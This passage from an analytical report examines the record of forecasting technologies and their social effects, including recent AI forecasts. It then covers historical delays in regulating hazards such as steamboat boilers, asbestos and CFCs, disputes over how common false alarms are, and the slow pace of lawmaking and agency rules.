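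Some critics object that the dilemma treats knowledge only as factual predictions of consequences. Much research now has a practical purpose from the beginning, so people can debate that purpose before there are any consequences to measure. These critics also reject the picture of a government controlling technology from outside, because it leaves out the researchers and companies who shape the technology from within.

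The history of lead supports these objections only up to a point. The additive's purpose was clear from the beginning, so anyone could have asked whether alcohol would serve it as well. But that purpose, to stop engines knocking, gave no hint of harm to children. And Midgley, who was well placed to shape the technology from within, had strong reasons not to look for that harm. Nordmann raises a more basic objection in *A forensics of wishing*, that anyone who treats the dilemma as a problem to solve has already assumed that people can design the future like a machine.

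Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation, a movement to bring public values into research, often cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engage deeply with the rest of his work. They refer to him most when they discuss how to learn about effects earlier. Collingridge expected people to keep making mistakes, and put more weight on choosing technologies that let them correct those mistakes quickly and cheaply. He also warned that experts who work for governments and large organisations tend to be too optimistic about the technologies their employers favour.

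## How well have people predicted technologies and their effects?

Collingridge's dilemma assumes that people can know little about a technology's effects while it is new. Researchers can check this against old forecasts, but nearly all the forecasts they have scored are about whether a technology would exist by a certain date, not how it would affect society. Someone could have correctly predicted in 1967 that businesses everywhere would use computers by 2000 without foreseeing online fraud.

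*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions of technologies in those years with their predictions of the technologies' effects. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on course to. Predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technologies, and specialists were no more accurate in their own fields than other people.

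### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

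Experts judged about 45 per cent of the 1967 forecasts in *The Year 2000* to be right. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the best and worst. The experts gave high marks to forecasts of satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, and low marks to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, but no other field exceeded 50 per cent. Albright's explanation is that people could already see in 1967 that computers and communications were steadily getting better and cheaper.

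Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so everything on the main list should have had a better than 83 per cent chance. Muehlhauser admits that the book is ambiguous, because Kahn and Wiener denied that they were predicting any particular aspect of the future. But a government that took the main list at face value would have prepared for more than fifty innovations that did not arrive in time.

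### Predicting whether and predicting when

In other collections, success rates for forecasts more than ten years ahead range from 14 to 76 per cent. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in how researchers define success.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference, with quantitative methods doing better than qualitative ones and short-range forecasts better than long-range ones. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so for a forecast made in 1990 for 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 38 per cent of forecasts of ten years or less succeeded, but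 only 14 per cent of longer ones.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much higher figure, an average score of 0.76. They took 81 statements about land warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score the accuracy of each from 0 to 1. A statement was entirely true if anyone in the world had built and tested such a system, offered it for sale or put it to use by 2020. A 1996 forecast of a weapon for 2020 would therefore count as correct even if the weapon appeared in 2001. It would have failed under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, which required the weapon to appear between about 2013 and 2027.

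It is easier, then, to predict that something will arrive than to predict when. Fye and colleagues similarly found that experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, while quantitative methods were better at predicting dates. A legislature can choose what to study by knowing what is likely to arrive, but it needs a date to know how soon the rules must be ready.

Kott and Perconti also found that forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, scored 0.87 on average, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. This fits Albright's result for computing. They did not count technologies that arrived without anyone on their list predicting them, which makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. They also did not score impact, because a weapon's impact depends on whether a war breaks out. Leaving out impact is reasonable when judging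 predictions about engineering, and it helps explain why researchers have so few scores for predictions about society.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30 per cent rule to forecasts about population, energy and the economy as well as technology, all looking at least ten years ahead. Of 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, she could verify 435, and 35 per cent of those succeeded. The rate was 37 per cent for technology and 18 per cent for the economy. Forecasts that extrapolated measured trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and those made by asking experts 16 per cent. However, all except one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the research organisation RAND, so the comparison mostly reflects how accurate that report was.

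Mullins concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, but her figures don't support this. After she removed some outliers, experts succeeded 17 per cent of the time, compared with her figure of 21 per cent for random guessing. Her test failed to show that experts did worse than chance, but that doesn't show they did better. She also found that longer-range forecasts were no less accurate. This may be because the scoring rule gives a thirty-year forecast a window of 18 years and a ten-year forecast a window of only six.

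### Why the scores are hard to trust

Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker that commissioned Mullins's study, warned readers against drawing major conclusions from it. The grant-maker found similar problems in all the studies of long-range forecasting it examined.

Vague wording makes some predictions hard to score. A 1964 prediction that weather forecasts would become reliable between 1972 and 1988 gave no standard of reliability, so a generous judge could mark it correct and a strict one could mark it wrong. *Futurist predictions*, a review of futurists' records, found that most predictions by Alvin Toffler, whose book *Future Shock* (1970) popularised the idea that change was coming too fast for people to absorb, were too vague to score.

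Forecasters can also build a good record by picking easy questions, such as whether the world's population will stay above five billion. Without a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time, nobody can tell whether a score of 76 per cent on one list shows more skill than 45 per cent on another. Forecasters have also seldom said how confident they were, and they often had little reason to care about accuracy because nobody planned to check their predictions.

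A tournament in 2022 avoided several of these faults. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose outcomes are known so far, on subjects including AI, energy and weapons. The 169 participants were experts and superforecasters; the superforecasters had outstanding records on short-range questions. The two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend, and even the median of their forecasts did not clearly beat it.

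### What Ogburn's committee foresaw in 1937

Ogburn tried to predict both inventions and their effects in *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), the government report on which he was research director. It ran to 450,000 words, and Time's *Whither Technology?* describes President Roosevelt taking it on a weekend cruise. The committee urged planning boards to start studying 13 inventions immediately:

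- the mechanical cotton picker
- air conditioning
- plastics
- the photoelectric cell
- artificial fibres made from cellulose
- synthetic rubber
- prefabricated houses
- television
- facsimile transmission
- car trailers
- petrol made from coal
- aircraft that could take off and land steeply
- tray agriculture, which grows plants without soil

At least eight of these became important within a few decades. Steep-flight aircraft never became ordinary family transport, and Americans had little use for petrol made from coal while oil was cheap.

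The list left out nuclear power, antibiotics, radar, jet engines and electronic computers. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, so a survey of existing inventions could not have included a reactor. Radar existed but was a military secret. Alexander Fleming had published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, but nobody had yet turned it into a usable drug. Ogburn expected inventions to take decades to spread, so it made sense to study those already in view, but the war sped up the development of several that were not.

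The committee's best social forecast was about the cotton picker. The committee warned that the machine could put many southern farm workers out of work, with especially severe effects on Black workers, and asked whether displaced workers would crowd into northern and western cities. Machines picked less than a tenth of the American crop around 1950 and nearly all of it by about 1970. Millions of Black southerners did move north and west, though economists disagree about how many lost their work to machines and how many left for better wages.

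This effect was easier to foresee than most because the job already existed, so the committee could ask how many people picked cotton and where they might go. Ogburn had more trouble with aircraft, which he thought in 1946 would slightly reduce the number of births. The sociologist Daniel Bell, quoted by Caslon Analytics, explained that Ogburn was reasoning from cars. Some families had put off having a child to afford a car, and he expected others to do the same for an aeroplane. But the comparison fails because most people who fly buy a ticket rather than a plane.

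The novelist H. G. Wells had more success in *Anticipations* (1901). The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80 per cent of the book's dozens of predictions were at least partly right. Wells considered how far people could travel to work in a tolerable time, and foresaw that cities would spread. If faster transport triples that distance in every direction, it multiplies the available land by nine. He was less perceptive about some machines, and could not imagine a submarine doing much except suffocating its crew. "Partly right" is a lenient standard, and people probably score Wells's predictions today because he was unusually good at making them.

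### What people expected of the telephone

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool compared predictions made about the telephone between 1876 and 1940 with what happened. Some early forecasts were very accurate. In 1878, when many telephones were still connected only in pairs by a private line, Alexander Graham Bell described a future network to British investors. He predicted that companies would lay telephone cables like gas and water pipes, with branches to homes, shops and offices, and that a central exchange would connect any two of them. Bell admitted that the plan was impractical at the time.

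A year later William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of errand boys. Preece and Bell both understood the device, but Pool thought the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with a sense of what customers would pay for. Bell also had partners who could work to make his forecast come true. Preece was partly right, since telephones did spread slowly in Britain, but his employer ran the telegraph and had little reason to welcome a competitor.

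The telephone's effects on cities were much harder to predict. It helped companies gather their offices in skyscrapers, where many messengers would otherwise have filled the lifts. It also helped companies put factories far from head office and people live in suburbs. Even someone who knew exactly how many telephones Chicago would have could not have predicted from that number whether the city would become denser or more spread out, because that also depended on lifts, trams, cars and the price of land.

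Many people expected the telephone to bring concerts and news into the home, as a company in Budapest did from 1893, but radio later took over most of that role. The industry also misjudged the demand for ordinary conversation. The sociologist Claude Fischer found in *America Calling* (1992) that American telephone companies spent decades promoting calls for business and household errands. They discouraged idle chat and began to promote social calls in earnest only in the 1920s. Their managers knew the equipment well, but they had learned the business from the telegraph, which people used for short, practical messages.

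### The recent record on AI

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

Even Todd, whose forecasts were more bullish than most, greatly underestimated AI's progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous challenges in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI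 seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

These misses are related, because one wrong guess about the trend can throw off the forecasts for every test. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster new one. Experts sometimes underestimate technology and sometimes overestimate it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems did reach that level. But the same experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

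Few forecasts of AI's social effects have been scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is useful because the same 421 people forecast both test scores and events in the wider world. They were an unusual group, recruited mostly through an AI newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
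|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did fairly well on the tests, with Cybench the main exception. They predicted about half the revenue that companies earned and about three times the actual level of public concern. An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis found that forecasts on the website Metaculus had also underestimated test scores but had somewhat overestimated economic indicators. Since people have both overestimated and underestimated effects, simply raising their forecasts would not correct the errors.

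Todd also notes that he and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or total economic output by now. But "no large change" is usually a safe prediction for a whole economy over 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts of AI's overall impact on society, but they are for 2040.

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon be better at reading scans. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article for the conservative website Townhall, reports that Hinton now admits he was wrong about jobs. A program can read scans very well without replacing radiologists, who also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Hospitals may also order more scans if AI makes each one cheaper to read.

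### Why trends predict capability better than consequences

A forecaster who extrapolates needs a quantity that people have measured in the same way for years. Computing has many, such as the cost of a calculation. Lafond, in *Forecasting Technological Progress*, reviews a decade of work on statistical models of such curves. In a simple version, the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount each year, plus a random shock. If σ is the typical size of the shock and the forecaster has m years of data, the variance of the error in a forecast τ years ahead is

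σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from shocks that add up over time, and the second from misjudging the trend. Suppose a cost falls by about 10 per cent a year, with shocks of about 10 per cent, and the forecaster has 20 years of data. Ten years ahead, the typical error is a factor of about 1.5. That is large, but the cost itself will have fallen by a factor of about 2.7, so the forecast is still useful. The formula assumes that the trend does not change, and many AI forecasters went wrong by assuming the same.

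A capability trend can also continue even if nobody knows which invention will sustain it. S. Colum Gilfillan made this point in the 1937 report, using the problem of flying in fog. Inventors were working on many solutions, so it was safer to predict that one would succeed than to predict which one. Effects on society are harder to predict this way because they depend on which invention succeeds. A video call and a faster train might both let two offices work together, but only the train needs land for a track.

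An effect also requires more things to happen than the invention itself does. For AI to put translators out of work, it must translate well enough and cheaply enough, clients must trust it, the law must allow it, and demand for translation must not grow enough to offset the lost work. If each of these five conditions has an 80 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is 33 per cent. A forecaster who correctly predicts that AI will translate well can therefore still be wrong about the jobs. *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, a set of university notes on the historian David Nye, points out that people also take time to decide what an invention is for. Until then, there is no record of use to extrapolate.

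Epoch AI suspects that its forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because good data was scarcer, and recommends collecting more. That should help, but many forecasters underestimated revenue growth even though they had revenue figures. They assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold.

AI may eventually improve such forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems in a summer 2026 tournament, but by too little to rule out chance. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, such as how one party's election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Predicting a technology's effects means answering a question of this kind. Such predictions are also hard to score, because no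 one can observe what would have happened without the technology, such as how cities would have developed without the telephone.

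## How long has it taken to act on warnings, and when was action early?

People seldom foresee what a technology will do to society, so much depends on how quickly they react once someone notices a problem. For six problems from the past two centuries, the dates are firm enough to separate knowledge delay (the wait for evidence) from decision delay (the wait for a binding measure).

| Problem | First use | First credible warning | First binding measure | Effective measure | Knowledge delay (years) | Decision delay (years) |
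|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boiler explosions, US | 1807 | 1816 | 1838 | 1852 | 9 | 22 |
| Asbestosis, Britain | 1879 | 1898 | 1931 | 1999 | 19 | 33 |
| Mesothelioma from asbestos, Britain | 1879 | 1960 | 1985 | 1999 | 81 | 25 |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | about 1930 | 1974 | 1978 (US), 1987 (treaty) | 1990 | 44 | 4 or 13 |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1972 | 1973 | 1976 | unclear | 1 | 3 |
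| Embryo research, Britain | 1969 | 1969 | 1990 | 1991 | 0 | 21 |

The date of the first credible warning is the hardest to settle. Choosing a later date counts some of the decision delay as knowledge delay, which makes a government look ignorant instead of negligent, even though the harm lasts just as long.

### Steamboats: a remedy that waited 35 years

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat came in 1816. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how Philadelphia's city council appointed a panel in 1817. The panel recommended two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering, and pressure tests like those for gun barrels. The state legislature ignored the advice. Congress did not require a locked valve and a yearly pressure test until 1852.

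Ignorance did play a part, because engineers disagreed about why boilers blew up. Some thought that water in a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. After about 60 people died on the *Helen McGregor* in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers, disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one.

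Most boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. On early boats, the engine's main shaft also drove the pump that fed water to the boiler, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. The fire kept burning, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

Congress had the institute's findings by 1837 but acted only after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists the obstacles as opposition from owners, disagreement about causes, and doubts about whether the Constitution let Congress interfere with private property. Alabama required inspections in 1826, but state laws applied only to travel within the state.

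The US Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838) required a boiler inspection every six months. Crew members whose negligence caused a death faced up to ten years' hard labour, and an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But the act gave inspectors no standard to apply, and their only pay was a five-dollar fee from the owner for each inspection.

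Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated how the two acts affected safety on the western rivers. The explosion rate fell by about 90 per cent, from 0.080 per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.008 in 1852, before the stronger act could have had any effect. They attribute the fall to better equipment and practice, and perhaps to closer supervision by owners. But people travelled about 40 times as far in total in 1852 as in 1825, so the number of explosions still rose from 4 to 16, and deaths from 30 to 238.

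After allowing for this trend and for the age and crowding of the boats, Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 act. After the 1852 act, they found that the explosion rate was about 65 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Projecting the earlier pattern forward, they expected a rate of 0.0095 for 1853, but the actual rate was 0.0022. At the projected pace of improvement, boats would have reached that rate in about 1864, so the act seems to have made them that safe about eleven years sooner. A new type of pump, which kept working while the boat was docked and had come into wide use shortly before 1852, may have caused part of the drop.

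### Asbestos: one material, two delays

Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked jagged and glass-like under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that officials ignored such reports without ever refuting them.

A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease. The man said ten people had been working in his room when he started, and he was the only one still alive. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, adding that he had heard factories now took more trouble over dust. Nobody checked whether the other workers had died, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Factory officials looked into asbestos again in 1912 and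 1917 and found too little evidence for further action. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

Two government inspectors, Merewether and Price, published the first proper health study in 1930. About a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they examined had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. None of those employed for less than four years had it, compared with 66 per cent of those employed for twenty years or more. These figures were probably too low, because the sickest workers had already left. Britain introduced dust regulations in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

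Bartrip, in *Too little, too late*, objects that hindsight has dominated histories of this period. His objection could change the length of both delays. If the first credible evidence was the 1930 study instead of Deane's report, the knowledge delay grows from 19 years to 51, and the decision delay shrinks from 33 years to one.

Deane's report alone probably couldn't have justified strict rules, since asbestos was one of four dusty trades she described that year. But it was reason enough to count deaths in the asbestos trade, and she had suggested which statistics to collect. Much of the ignorance after 1898 therefore came from a failure to investigate.

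Ignorance is a much better excuse for failing to prevent mesothelioma, a normally rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. The cancer took about 40 years on average to appear after exposure to asbestos, so no inspector in 1898 could have known about it. Researchers in South Africa reported 47 cases in 1960 and found earlier asbestos exposure in all but two. Some of the patients had played on waste dumps as children, and a few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease.

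Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused the disease. Yet the general dust limit Britain brought in after 1969 took no account of cancer, although inspectors applied a stricter limit to blue asbestos, the type they most suspected. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999, and an EU-wide ban took full effect in 2005. Gee and Greenberg cite estimates implying 250,000 to 400,000 deaths from asbestos in the EU over about 35 years.

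The long wait for symptoms also made it easy to believe that the problem was over. Factories had usually become less dusty since the sick workers' first exposure, and nobody could measure the danger of the new conditions for another twenty years or more. In 1964, researchers suggested that dust control at a factory in Rochdale might have removed the hazard completely. That same year, the American doctor Irving Selikoff reported finding asbestosis in 339 of 392 workers with at least twenty years' exposure, mostly from using asbestos as insulation.

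### CFCs: a long ignorance and a fairly quick decision

Thomas Midgley, who had also promoted leaded petrol, led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 to replace poisonous and flammable refrigerants. CFCs don't burn and hardly react with anything, so they would have passed an ordinary safety test. The British scientist James Lovelock, who first detected them throughout the lower atmosphere, wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard there.

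In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that their stability was the problem. Because almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged and can react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from most ultraviolet light.

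The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, four years after the hypothesis that CFCs could destroy ozone was published and before anyone had measured any loss. Manufacturers already had other propellants. CFCs remained legal in refrigerators, foams and solvents, where there were fewer substitutes. The European Community did less, freezing its CFC production capacity in 1980 and cutting the use of CFCs in spray cans by 30 per cent.

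In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole. The treaty first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which would have let chlorine keep building up. In 1990 governments agreed to end use in those countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

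The delay between warning and action was therefore 4, 13 or 16 years, depending on which measure counts as action, but all of these are much shorter than the 44 years before the warning. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the agency's director allows that people may have missed clues before 1974. Ignorance was still the main obstacle. Because CFCs persist for decades, even action within 13 years came too late to prevent all the harm. The agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following half-century.

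### Acting before anyone was hurt

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford made the first such molecules in 1972. Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which can cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he had put this off in 1971 when a colleague warned him that the bacteria might escape.

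Scientists published a letter about the risks in 1973, and in July 1974 Berg and ten others asked researchers everywhere to pause the experiments that worried them most. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California the following February. They agreed to keep a few experiments off limits and to resume most of the work with precautions that matched each experiment's estimated danger. Riskier experiments would require more tightly sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

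The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound researchers the agency funded but not private companies. As the work came to look less dangerous, the agency began relaxing the rules in 1978 and within a few years exempted most experiments.

The pause lasted only about seven months, but nobody can show that it or the guidelines prevented an illness. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that specialists can agree quickly on laboratory safety, though it reveals little about harder social questions.

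Robert Edwards and his colleagues reported fertilising human eggs in a laboratory in 1969, and ethical objections followed at once. The first baby conceived this way was born in 1978. The British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, and its 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping research embryos alive for more than 14 days. At about that age, the first sign of the body's axis appears and the embryo can rarely split into twins any more. Parliament wrote both recommendations into law in November 1990, and the authority began work in 1991.

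Parliament passed the act 21 years after the objections were first raised, about as long as Congress took to legislate on steamboats. The response looks fast only when measured from the Warnock report. The obstacle was moral disagreement, which new discoveries were unlikely to settle.

A quicker decision on embryo research would probably have had a different result. In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill that would in effect have banned the research, but it ran out of parliamentary time. Two medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing scheme, and in 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to let the research continue. People can reasonably disagree about whether those five years were a failure to act or time well spent, depending on whether they support the research.

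### What the "Late lessons" volumes set out to do

The asbestos history is one of 14 case studies in the 2001 volume from the European Environment Agency, an EU body that supplies information for environmental policy. The agency asked specialists to date the early warnings about a hazard, describe how people used or ignored them, and set out the costs. The editors drew 12 lessons from the cases. They urged governments to monitor for early signs of harm, compare alternatives, keep regulators independent, and act when they have reasonable grounds for concern.

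The preface describes asbestos cancer and ozone loss as surprises, but it also calls the 1898 report on asbestos a clear and credible warning. Both can be true if the warning was about lung scarring and the surprise was mesothelioma. The preface also concludes that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. This conclusion fits poorly with the twelve lessons, at least nine of which are about gathering or judging information.

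The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added cases such as leaded petrol, tobacco smoke and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. The agency's main conclusions from the cases of past harm were that people had more than enough evidence to act much earlier, that businesses were slow and sometimes obstructive, and that independent research was valuable. In 1956, officials attributed the disease at Minamata to a factory's waste, but the company didn't stop using the process responsible until 1968.

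The editors chose the cases with advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental and occupational health specialists that Selikoff helped found. They chose authors who had already studied their subjects closely. Such people know where to find old warnings, but they may also be more likely to consider those warnings clear.

The larger problem is that the editors mostly started from known harms. Suppose 50 new products turn out to be dangerous, and governments deal with 30 promptly and 20 late. Every case in a book about those 20 would involve delay, even though governments usually acted promptly. Prompt action also leaves less to write about. For example, the American regulator Frances Kelsey withheld approval from the sedative thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, and the United States largely escaped the birth defects it caused elsewhere.

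PreventionWeb reports that five of the stories in the agency's second volume illustrate the benefits of responding quickly. But these stories were chosen, like the others, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often governments respond quickly.

### How common are false alarms?

Critics of precaution complain that governments often regulate harmless things. The editors of the first volume invited industry representatives to send in examples and received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that others had described as over-regulation, and agreed with that description in four (*The precautionary principle and false alarms*).

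To count as a false alarm, a case had to involve a regulatory measure against a suspected risk. Later evidence also had to show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk was not real. Their list of cases breaks down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm but no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
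| Critics looked at too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Only two of the four false alarms were about the safety of a technology. The United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener, in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does not do so in people. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animal studies suggested it was harmful, and approved few further uses of irradiation until the 1980s.

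The other two were about predicted epidemics. The government encouraged extra planting in 1971 because of a corn disease, and in 1976 it set out to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. About 40 million Americans had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because of reports of a rare nerve disorder, and the swine flu epidemic never came.

Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might count differently. Of the 32 cases they classified as either a real risk or a false alarm, four were false alarms, a much higher share than four in 88. The evidence on some of the unsettled cases may also have changed since. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not increase the risk of brain cancer. Proving safety is harder than proving harm. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer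 had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category.

Because the definition of a false alarm requires government action, it also excludes some harmful mistakes. Bendectin, a drug for sickness in pregnancy, is among the 11 unregulated alarms. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects. Later research did not support the claims, and American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. The case does not count as a false alarm, although pregnant women went without the product for thirty years.

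The sociologist Allan Mazur got a very different result by counting warnings whether or not a government acted on them. According to a review in Resources, his book *True Warnings and False Alarms* re-examined 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971, taken from an earlier researcher's list. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when officials or campaigners raised them. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was right.

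The two studies even disagree about the same events. Mazur treats the 1959 American scare over weedkiller on cranberries as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner put it among the unsettled cases. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but they did not count both in the same sample. Their evidence does show that people who complain of needless regulation are often wrong about the science.

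### Does society consistently act late?

Mazur sampled alarms, Hansen and Tickner sampled complaints about regulation, and the agency's editors mostly sampled harms. None of them started with a set of technologies and followed every one, so their results can't show how often society acts late on a new technology. The dated cases show repeated long delays in different countries and centuries. To show that such delays happen consistently, a researcher would also need to count the technologies that caused little harm and those that governments controlled in time.

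A fairer sample would be a list drawn up before the results were known, such as the 13 inventions that Ogburn's committee singled out in 1937. At least two of them are connected with harms in the agency's volumes. Air conditioning used CFCs, and some plastics are made from vinyl chloride, a gas that caused liver cancer in factory workers. Facsimile transmission and growing plants without soil have no chapter in either volume. Even a careful study of all 13 would leave wide uncertainty. If it found late action on two, and the list were a random sample, the true share of new technologies with late action could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 45 per cent.

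## Why do institutions and publics respond slowly, and does law always lag?

Even with good evidence of harm, a government usually needs years to act. A legislature has to take up the subject, an agency may have to write detailed rules, and judges may have to decide whether those rules are lawful. Writers who worry about the pacing problem, such as the American law professor Gary Marchant, argue that lawmakers write rules for present conditions and that changing those rules takes longer than it used to. Critics reject the idea that law and technology are in a race.

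### Where the years go

A legislature can deal with only a few problems in any session, and it often waits for a disaster before choosing one. After acting, it may not return to the subject for decades. In 1990 the US Congress wrote a schedule of requirements that grew stricter the more a state's air exceeded the ozone limit, then 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already had to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the schedule no longer made sense, and long litigation followed. Congress could have avoided this mistake without foreseeing any new technology, because the law itself provided for the change.

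Delays at agencies are easier to measure. In 2009 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets rules for American workplaces, is much slower. Its standards from 1981 to 2010 took between 15 months and 19 years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards* (2012). The magazine Safety+Health gives the figures by decade:

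| Decade | Standards finished | Average time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 |
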